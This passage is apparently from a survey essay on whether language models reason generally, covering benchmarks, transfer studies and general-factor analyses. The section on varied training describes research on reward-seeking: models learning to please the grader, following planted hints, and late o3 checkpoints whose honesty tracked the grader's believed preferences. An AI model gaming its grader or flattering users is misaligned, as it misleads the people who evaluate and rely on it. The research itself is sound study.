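The November scores again come from Mowshowitz, and the one for Anthropic's Fable is in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The public games need a separate row because ARC Prize described them as easier than the private games in its launch paper, but its later testing policy described them as harder than the private games that testers use for leading models.

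The two setups differ in what a model retains between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it grows long. OpenAI had found that its July model was losing all its hidden reasoning after every move, and the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move.

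Neither setup gives the model hints about the games. Across six levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one. Most of the gap seems to come from lost memory, since the model found the rules at every level of effort when it could keep its earlier thinking. At the highest effort in the adapted setup, it also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of game levels.

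ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a truly general system should cope with the minimal interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize also made the first point in reply to OpenAI. The standard setup is a good way to compare models with one another, but the adapted setup is fairer for comparing models with people, because human players don't forget their thoughts after every move.

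A setup can also contain strategies that people worked out for particular games, and then a higher score is much weaker evidence of the model's own ability. One such setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the strategies did not carry over to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without the setup.

The later scores are strong evidence against the Foundation's view in March that a model's reasoning extends only as far as its knowledge of the domain. By November, models could work out the rules of games that nobody had described to them. Because the games were private, the models could not simply have memorised them, but developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize calls the results meaningful progress towards generalization but not proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of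 the real world.

### School-level knowledge and everyday problems

Puzzles like these are weak tests of verbal reasoning about ordinary things. A better test has to assume some knowledge, but its designers can limit this to what almost every test-taker will have. *GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) requires no knowledge beyond school level. It contains 365 original problems and three variants of each, for 1,460 in all.

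In one of their problems, five people stand in order of age. Two are 12, and one is 35, which is 16 less than the combined ages of the other four. D is five years older than B, E is older than A, C stands next to D, and A stands next to B. A comes from Morocco, and the second-youngest person comes from South Africa. The task is to multiply all of C's possible ages together.

The four younger people's ages must add up to 51, and two of them are twelve, so the other two add up to 27. D's age then allows three possibilities, but two of them would make A the second-youngest, which the clues rule out for the person from Morocco. That leaves the ages 10, 12, 12, 17 and 35, with C either 12 or 35, and the answer is 420. The original also contains clues about clothes and shoes, which don't affect the answer. Solving it requires no knowledge beyond addition, but it is easy to lose track of a case.

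The best of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro, got 62.8% of the problems right, and GPT-5 got 58.6%. Liu and colleagues sorted the problems into eight kinds of challenge and found two particularly difficult for models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.8% on choosing the best strategy and 55.7% on "semantic interference", which covers problems with misleading details or rules that defy common sense.

The 62.8% result shows that models at the start of 2026 still failed many problems that required no specialist knowledge. Liu and colleagues compare this with models' almost perfect scores on many mathematics and physics tests, and conclude that the models' reasoning depends heavily on the domain. The comparison doesn't establish that models reasoned worse about everyday matters than about physics, because the team removed problems that top models could easily solve before fixing the final set. Removing the easy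 questions from a mathematics test in the same way would lower its scores too.

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) object both to exams that depend on obscure facts and to puzzles cut off from practical life. Their 820 problems, 205 of them private, combine several kinds of reasoning in one realistic request. In one, a historian asks which building hosted the meeting described in a letter dated 4 October 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States didn't introduce until 1963, so the letter is suspect and the meeting probably never happened. Another problem adds weights to the old puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, so that the textbook solution no longer works.

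For 528 of the problems, experts broke the ideal answer down into separate criteria, usually about six, so that a partly correct answer earns part of the marks. Five language models act as judges. To combine their marks, Patel and colleagues use the equation

*y* = *a*(*θ* − *b*) + *γ* + random error,

where *y* is the mark on a stretched scale. The difficulty of the problem is *b*, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The judge's leniency is *γ*. The model's ability, *θ*, is its final score. The equation lets the testers treat a run that crashed as missing, where a simple average would count it as a wrong answer.

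The strongest model had an ability score of about 1.63. It got full marks on about 39% of the problems, which required a perfect average over five attempts. In a pilot study, people who could use any tools, including language models, averaged 0.13. The best 15 of them reached 1.73, but on a small sample of problems and with only about 15 minutes for each.

GIM limits the need for specialist knowledge, but its questions still require facts. A model that fails to identify the false letter might not have checked it, or might have lacked information about when ZIP codes began. Patel and colleagues rely on such facts being widely available. That is fair for a person who can look them up, but it leaves the cause of a model's failure uncertain.

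Both tests offer a better way to separate reasoning from knowledge, by comparing a model's results with and without its reasoning steps. The model's stored knowledge stays much the same, so a change in score must come mostly from how it uses that knowledge. On the GENERAL365 problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 54.9% in its reasoning mode and 37.6% in its chat mode. On GIM, the open model Gemma 4 31B had an ability of 0.17 with a medium amount of reasoning and −0.85 with none.

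Patel and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helps more with logical and quantitative problems than with those about world knowledge. When they raised the reasoning budget from medium to high, ability rose by an average of 0.26 on logical problems and 0.22 on quantitative ones, but only by 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge. If the extra steps mainly helped models recall facts, one would expect world knowledge to gain the most. Reasoning and knowledge therefore seem to be at least partly separable in current models, even though nearly every real problem needs some of each.

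### Reasoning and knowledge questions in one exam

Humanity's Last Exam now exists in a version that reports the two separately. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisations behind the original, with 500 questions labelled as reasoning and 500 as knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published these scores in October:

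| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models get one attempt at each question, write out the answer themselves and have no tools, and another language model checks the answer. Each half has 500 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the gaps of 20 and 28 points between the halves are far too large to be due to chance.

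The scores make it unlikely that leading models pass expert exams mostly by remembering facts, because the models do worst on the questions that supposedly depend on facts. Claude Opus 5.5's four-point overall lead comes entirely from the knowledge half, so it is not a lead in reasoning.

This doesn't show that these models are better at reasoning than at recalling facts, because nobody has shown that the two halves are equally difficult on any common scale. The knowledge half may contain more obscure material. The original exam was built from questions that the models of the time got wrong, and this selection favours facts that seldom appear in print. Later models had improved at reasoning, and that alone could produce a gap between the halves.

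Artificial Analysis also doesn't explain the labels in its announcement, which gives the size of each half but no rule for sorting the questions. Hardly any expert question tests only reasoning or only knowledge. A problem in quantum chemistry may require both a long derivation and an equation that few people know. If a model had the necessary facts for 90% of the reasoning questions and reasoned correctly on 87% of those, it would score about 78%, and part of its shortfall would come from missing knowledge.

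A more direct experiment would ask the model every question twice, once as written and once with the necessary facts supplied. The rise in the score would show how much missing facts had lowered the original result. Any remaining errors would be better evidence of weak reasoning than a low score on questions labelled in advance as tests of reasoning.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Researchers can also keep the task and change its rules, so that remembered answers no longer work. In 2023, Wu and colleagues did this with eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. In one, models had to add numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, 15 + 16 is 32 instead of 31, because 5 and 6 make eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Another task swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position of chess.

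Models of that time, including GPT-4, did substantially and consistently worse under the altered rules, though usually still better than chance. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the models had some general skill at the tasks but often relied on narrow procedures that worked only in the familiar version. They also asked simple questions to check that a model understood the new rule.

Scores can also fall because an unfamiliar rule makes slips more likely, even when the reasoner understands the method. Most people can add in base 9 once someone explains it, but they make more slips because they can't rely on sums they know by heart. These slips add up over the steps of a long problem. If the unfamiliar rule lowers accuracy on each of ten steps from 99% to 95%, the success rate for the whole problem drops from 90% to 60%.

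To separate memorisation from difficulty, researchers would need a comparison task that is just as hard but follows familiar rules, or results from people on both versions. Giving the model more time would also help. If it corrects its mistakes and recovers most of the loss, it already had the general method. If it keeps giving the answer that fits the old rule, memorisation is the better explanation. Memorisation and difficulty are also hard to separate in GENERAL365's semantic interference problems, because these are different problems from the others, not altered versions of them. GPT-5 scored 57.2% on them and 58.6% overall, a much smaller gap than Gemini 3 Pro's.

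In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages to test a narrower question, whether models can follow the meaning of an instruction when common patterns in text favour a different answer. They described each language in words and gave no examples of it. They did not measure a fall in scores. The five test conditions were GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode, all well behind the best models of 2026.

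In one experiment, models wrote stories from three kinds of prompt. The first was for an ordinary English story. The second was the same but also listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. The third presented those pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the story had to be in that language. If models only copied from the prompt, the rare pairs would appear about equally often whenever the prompt listed them. These pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical GPT-4o story when the model only had to write ordinary English, and 57% when it had to use the new language. OLMo and the reasoning version of Qwen showed a similar contrast. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, used hardly any rare pairs, and its results did not differ reliably between those two conditions.

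Harder tasks required models to translate into an invented language. In one case, the prompt and the correct answer shared no characters. Some models produced exact matches. The team searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

The story experiment avoids much of the problem with altered arithmetic because the same letter pairs appeared under different instructions, so the contrast doesn't depend on whether the new language was harder to write. This is good evidence that a model's output can depend on what an instruction means as well as on which words tend to occur together. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only this, and explicitly do not present their results as evidence of reasoning. Using a rule from a prompt is only one part of solving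 a problem, and most of these tasks supplied the full rule, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover it.

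## Transfer between subjects

On the strongest reading of "general reasoning", a system uses a single ability in every subject, so improving that ability in one subject improves results in the others. A student who learned to find gaps in geometric proofs would also get better at finding gaps in legal arguments. The alternative is a collection of separate skills, such as one for geometry and one for law, that together cover many subjects.

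One set of scores is not enough to tell whether a model uses the same ability in different subjects. Suppose two models both score 60% in mathematics and 60% in law, but one relies on a single ability in both subjects and the other on two unrelated skills. If engineers then train both on mathematics alone until they score 80% in it, the law score of the model with the shared ability should rise too, perhaps to 70%, while the other model's stays at 60%. Correlations between scores across many models can't replace this experiment, because even the four editions of the imagined exam database would produce them.

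The experiment also needs a control. A law score can rise after mathematical training because the model has learned to put its answer in the format the marking program accepts, or because almost any further training would have raised it. The fairest comparison is with a copy of the model trained for just as long on material that teaches nothing useful.

### Near and far transfer in people

Schools long defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind, whether or not pupils later used them. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they had clearly improved, then tested them on other shapes and on larger rectangles. People improved on these too, but only by about half as much or less. Thorndike and Woodworth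 concluded that practice carries over only as far as two tasks share "identical elements", such as facts, habits or steps in a method. In 1924 Thorndike tested more than 8,000 high-school pupils at the start and end of a year, and found that the subjects they had taken made little difference to how much their general test scores improved.

Psychologists call improvement on similar tasks near transfer and improvement on dissimilar ones far transfer, but for most of the twentieth century they did not agree on where to draw the line. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) proposed six dimensions for measuring the distance: the subject matter, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, whether the person works alone or with others, and the form of the task, such as writing or speaking. Suppose a student learns in biology class to change only one condition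 at a time in an experiment on mice. Doing the same with rats the next day is near transfer on all six dimensions. Noticing at a family dinner a year later that a claim about wages and immigration relies on a comparison where two conditions changed at once is far transfer on nearly all of them. Barnett and Ceci also distinguished what a person learns, which can be a fixed procedure or a general principle, from whether the situation prompts them to use it.

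Evidence for far transfer from training a single skill is weak. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of working-memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tests. Effects on more distant abilities, such as reasoning, were small or absent, and the small ones fell to zero after the team allowed for unpublished failures and compared trainees with people who had done another engaging activity.

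Broad education seems to transfer better. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. But school teaches many subjects at once, so pupils may just be learning many of the separate skills that IQ tests require.

### Ennis and McPeck on critical thinking

Philosophers of education disagreed about whether a general ability to think well could exist. John McPeck argued in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) that thinking is always about something, so a course in thinking as such makes no more sense than a course in writing about nothing in particular. His better argument was that standards of evidence differ between subjects. A mathematician asks for a proof, a historian for documents from the time, and a physician for a trial with a control group. Someone who doesn't know a subject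 cannot judge what counts as a good reason in it, so McPeck thought students needed more knowledge of the subjects themselves.

Robert Ennis, who had worked on definitions and tests of critical thinking since the 1960s, replied in *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1989) that even if all thinking is about some subject, the same principle can apply in many subjects. The philosopher Harvey Siegel gave the example of a cyclist, who always rides some particular bicycle but learns to ride bicycles in general. One of Ennis's principles is that a conflict of interest is a reason to trust a source less. It applies equally to a chemist paid by the manufacturer and to a dealer vouching for a painting they are trying to sell.

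McPeck answered in 1990 that principles this general are too obvious to be worth a course, and that the difficult part is knowing enough to apply them. "Consider other explanations" helps a physician looking at a rash, but not someone who can't name another disease that causes one. Ennis accepted that background knowledge is essential. He also did not expect principles to transfer between subjects without help, and recommended teaching them explicitly and practising them in several subjects.

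Part of this dispute is empirical. Abrami, Bernard and colleagues (2008) reviewed 117 studies of teaching critical thinking and classified the courses using Ennis's scheme. Courses that taught general principles separately from any subject raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations on average. Courses that immersed students in a subject without stating any principles raised them by 0.09, and courses that combined subject teaching with a separate strand on general principles raised them by 0.94. The weak result for immersion counts against McPeck, although many of the tests measured general critical thinking and so favoured courses that taught it. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) similarly found that graduate students of psychology and medicine, who constantly deal with uncertain evidence, became better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while chemistry students did not.

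People seem to carry some principles from one subject to another, provided they learn them as principles. None of this evidence suggests that practice on any material strengthens a single ability used in every subject.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

Researchers can control training much more tightly with a language model. They usually start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text (pretraining), and then apply reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

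In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. Another learned to imitate full, correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

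| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Health-care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
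| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all of these scores, whereas imitation improved some and sharply lowered others. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found the same pattern across model sizes and families.

Some of the most dramatic results probably have little to do with reasoning. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a score of 10.7% is well below chance, and the base model must often have failed to answer in a form that the marking program could read. The 2.3% on HaluEval, another yes-or-no test, looks like the same problem in reverse. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. Calculated from the individual scores, this index is about 84% for reinforcement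 learning (the paper prints 79.6%), but it drops to 15% without ACPBench. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are better evidence and still substantial.

Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation does damage because it disturbs the model's internal representations more than reinforcement learning does. They measured how far the model's internal activity moved on each group of tests. On mathematics it moved 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation, as their explanation would predict. But on tests that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most harm, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. A second imitation model, which learned from shorter solutions, moved 113.7 units on those tests yet lost less accuracy, so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation.

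Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also varied the training subject. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 prompts from one of three sources. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems and to questions from the web, which were mostly scientific. For ordinary chat requests, a second model scored each reply according to what people tend to prefer, without access to a correct answer.

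| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | 77.6 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematical training did, and all three kinds of training improved programming by about 24 points, although the mathematics and web prompts contained almost no programming. Mathematical training had a clearer advantage on harder problems. It raised the AIME score from 7.7% to 14.3%, while chat training raised it to only 11.7%. Chat training's 7.6-point gain on MATH500 came mostly from fewer reasoning errors, which accounted for 6.6 points, while fewer formatting errors accounted for 1.0.

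Science is the exception. Mathematical training did not change the GPQA score, although it added 15 points in Huan and colleagues' larger model, and training on mostly scientific questions seems to have lowered the score by 4.5 points. That drop may be chance, because GPQA's hardest set, which both teams used, has only 198 questions, giving each score a sampling error of about 3.5 points. The two studies' disagreement about mathematical training is too large to be chance. It may come from model size, the training problems, or the answer length each team allowed.

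None of Yin and colleagues' eight training runs on this Qwen model served as a placebo. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, an effect that was much weaker in other model families. If random rewards can raise a mathematics score, then a rise after chat training doesn't show that the model learned anything from chat that is useful in mathematics. It may only have begun to use abilities it already had. Sala and colleagues found the same weakness in studies of people, where much of the apparent far transfer vanished once researchers compared trainees with people who had done some other activity.

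These tests are also "far" on only one of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. The subject changes, but the model still receives a short written question, often with a single checkable answer, in much the same setting as in training.

### Common and rare subjects

Cheng and colleagues suggest why some subjects gain so easily from training in others. They collected problems in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and tested each trained model on all six domains.

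Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after training in almost any domain, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly after training in the same domain. This held for both model sizes. Within mathematics and programming, training in other domains raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones. It barely raised scores on the hardest tests of all, such as the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

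They hypothesize that the first three subjects are common in pretraining data and the others are rare. A base model was trained on many worked solutions in algebra, so it already contains the methods but doesn't reliably use them. Any training that rewards careful work may make it use them more often. The model has learned little about a kind of puzzle that hardly appears in the pretraining text, so it has to learn the method from examples of that puzzle.

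If this hypothesis is right, a base model should often be able to solve mathematics problems that it usually gets wrong, given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. Training that raises the 5% to 50% would greatly improve the model's single-attempt results without enabling it to solve a problem it could never solve before. On AIME, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, the trained versions stayed ahead of their base models however many attempts both had. The larger trained model also stayed ahead of its base model on AIME, which the hypothesis explains less well.

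Two 7-billion-parameter models from other teams, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 80.8% and 87.0% on MATH500, better than the 77.3% of Cheng and colleagues' model, which trained on all six domains. On zebra puzzles, they scored 1.0% and 0.6%, while Cheng and colleagues' model scored 39.4%. These puzzles give partial credit, so even careless guesses should earn something, and scores so close to zero suggest that the mathematical models often failed to produce a readable answer. Even so, a model with a single strong, general ability to deduce would be unlikely to do so badly on puzzles that require only deduction.

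The pattern may have causes other than rarity. Logic puzzles and tables also require unusual answer formats, and some of the tests in the rare domains were harder. To separate these causes, researchers would have to pretrain models on different amounts of logic text, then give them all the same reinforcement learning.

Training in one subject can also make a model worse at another. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on simple programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Scores on harder programming tasks hardly changed. Training on a mixture of all six domains avoided such losses and matched or beat single-domain training on most tests. Because the mixture had six times as many problems, this result is stronger evidence that the subjects hardly interfered with one another than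 that they helped one another.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer varies sharply with the training domain. A model can learn quickly in one domain without improving in any other, while slower progress in another domain helps in many. The paper therefore proposes a training schedule that chooses the next domain partly by its estimated benefit to the rest. It estimates this benefit from gradients, the directions in which training would change the model's parameters. Practice in one domain should help in another if their gradients are similar. If all the domains depended on a single ability, a gain in any of them would tend to bring gains in the others, and the schedule would be unnecessary. The results look more like Thorndike and Woodworth's partly shared elements, with some elements shared much more widely than others.

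### Varied training and the habits it spreads

If transfer depends on shared elements, training on a greater variety of tasks should favour the elements that most tasks share. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for how traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across them.

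Training on many environments can favor general strategies over tricks that work in only one, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps. With one environment, a trick that works only there gets 1,000 steps of practice, the same as a general strategy. If the steps are split evenly across 100 environments, each trick gets 10 steps, while a strategy that works in all of them still gets 1,000. The general strategy can then win out even if it starts out rare or is slightly less effective than the best trick in each environment.

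Some strategies work across subjects, such as checking an answer before giving it or breaking a problem into parts. Another is to work out what the grader will reward and supply that. This would raise scores in mathematics, law and chemistry, and researchers who measured transfer only by scores would record the gains as better reasoning in all three.

Habits can also spread when the reward has nothing to do with them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself, the change in how common it is after one training step is

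Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, *T* is the average of *s*, and *ω* is the factor by which the step changes the probability of that answer. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint in the question. If a training step makes those answers 1.1 times as likely on average and the rest 0.9 times as likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, and agreement with the hint rises from 50% to 55%. It doesn't matter whether the reward was for agreeing or for something that tends to go with it.

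Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on four-choice arithmetic questions. Each question included another person's suggested answer, and the model was rewarded only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. A suggestion that is right half the time is much more reliable than guessing among four options, so a model that is weak at arithmetic can get more reward by agreeing than by calculating. The equation closely predicted how this tendency to agree grew. Such a model might appear to have improved on an exam in any other subject if the questions happened to contain good hints.

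Researchers have looked for the habit of pleasing the grader in a much stronger model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model asked for a random odd number answered 4 after reading stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

To measure how strongly a model follows the grader's preference over other people's, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users or developers prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies behave differently, each in the direction of the grader's preference, the model is following the grader. This difference tended to grow from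 early to late versions, while the differences for other pairs of authorities stayed close to zero. In late versions, even honesty depended much more on what the model believed the grader preferred.

Not all reinforcement learning seems to produce this effect. In December, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on checkable answers, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to overturn the one for o3, but it means that a gain across subjects need not come from a habit of pleasing the grader.

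## The general factor in benchmark scores

Transfer experiments are slow because researchers have to retrain a model for each subject they study. Benchmark scores already exist for thousands of models, and several teams have searched them for a common dimension, or general factor. They took the idea and the methods from research on human intelligence.

### Spearman's finding and the first principal component

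In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, contributed to all the scores. Later studies confirmed the pattern in many populations. People's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

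Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical fact that scores vary mostly along one dimension from Spearman's theory that a single mental ability causes this. Principal component analysis, the standard calculation, can establish only the statistical fact.

The analyst first rescales every test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the total variance of *K* tests equal to *K*. The analyst then gives each test a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and adds up each test-taker's weighted scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most across test-takers. Its variance is called an eigenvalue, and dividing it by *K* gives the component's share of the total variance.

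In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, *r*. The best weights are then equal, at 1/√*K* each. In the variance of the weighted sum, the tests themselves contribute 1 and the correlations between them contribute (*K* − 1)*r*. The first component's share is therefore

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60% of the variance in scores. This share also depends on the number of tests. At the same correlation, it is 75% for two tests and 52% for thirty. Even with five uncorrelated tests, it is 20%. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the share is at least what the formula gives for their average.

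Factor analysis is a related method that sets aside the part of each score specific to one test, including measurement error, and analyzes only what the tests share. Its percentages therefore tend to be lower than those from principal components.

### Thomson's many small abilities

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered a rival explanation in which the same correlations arise without any single cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent small abilities, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. A person's score is the sum of those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5. By the formula above, five such tests yield a "general factor" that accounts for 60% of the variance, although no single ability matters much to any test.

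More overlap in the abilities that tests draw on is enough to raise their correlation. If each test draws on 70% of the abilities, the tests correlate at 0.7 and the first component of five tests explains 76% of the variance in their scores.

Thomson's small abilities resemble the "identical elements" that Thorndike and Woodworth used to explain transfer. Thomson's theory and the theory of *g* predict the same correlations but different effects of training. Raising *g* would improve every score, while practising a few small abilities would improve scores only on the tests that use them. Krakauer also mentions later theories in which improving one ability makes others easier to develop, as when better reading makes mathematics easier to learn. This would also produce positive correlations.

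### One factor in hundreds of models

Researchers apply these methods to AI by treating models as the test-takers. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took the models' scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Most of their 12 tests came from MMLU subjects, and the rest covered school arithmetic, everyday situations and ambiguous sentences.

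Every pair of the 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. In a factor analysis that also included a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. This share is not directly comparable with the principal component shares in other studies, because a first principal component of the same data would account for at least (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12 = 75%.

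The correlations were much higher than in people, partly because people get tired and distracted, which makes their scores less reliable and weakens the correlations between tests. If two human tests each have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.63 shows up as only about 0.50. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97. Another reason is that the models' tests were less varied than those in a good human battery, with none for spatial ability, memory span or speed.

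Tests of seemingly separate subjects measured nearly the same thing. Scores on law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on health, while two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam correlated at only 0.35. The mathematics correlation was probably low partly because the average model got less than a third of the four-choice questions right, and guessing would get a quarter. Scores that close to the guessing level depend largely on luck.

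Krakauer describes Ilić and Gignac as concluding that their factor represents achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and not intelligence. But Ilić and Gignac say it is unclear which of the two it represents, because a test of intelligence needs novel problems and a model may have trained on problems similar to those in the tests. None of their 12 tests was a good measure of fluid ability either, and two of the three they put in that category were mathematics tests.

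In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used results from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on a more demanding set of 10 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. They took this as a sign that many current benchmarks measure the same construct.

They also gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology. One was a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of fluid ability in which the test-taker works out the missing cell of a three-by-three pattern. The models' scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with their average on general benchmarks, but with just ten models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The models also did worse with pictures than with text on all three tests, so weak vision may explain the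 result better than weak reasoning.

Creative tasks show a similar pattern to ordinary benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) compared 83 models in six domains of creativity, and one component explained 81.5% of the variance in scores. That component remained after the analysts controlled for fluid reasoning, and its share of the variance hardly changed when they left out story-writing.

A 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this with Ilić and Gignac's result and attributes the conflict to studies that do not meet the method's preconditions, one of which is a set of tests broad enough to cover most relevant aspects of intelligence. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that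 Burnell and colleagues had only 29 models. It also reports that their comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so one broader factor could underlie all three.

### Newer models are better at everything

Models differ from human test-takers in ways that can produce a general factor without a general ability. The most obvious difference is that developers build each new model to improve on the last. Suppose five tests measure five unrelated skills, and developers work on all five skills, raising the score on each test by 10 points a year. An analyst collects models from five successive years. Within any one year, scores on each test vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. Yearly progress adds a variance of 200 to each test and differences within a year add 25, so any two tests correlate at 200/225 = 0.89. The first component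 accounts for 91% of the total variance, even though no skill helps with any other.

Krakauer found almost the same share in real data. The full dataset covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH), the programming test HumanEval, and the science test GPQA. Among these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

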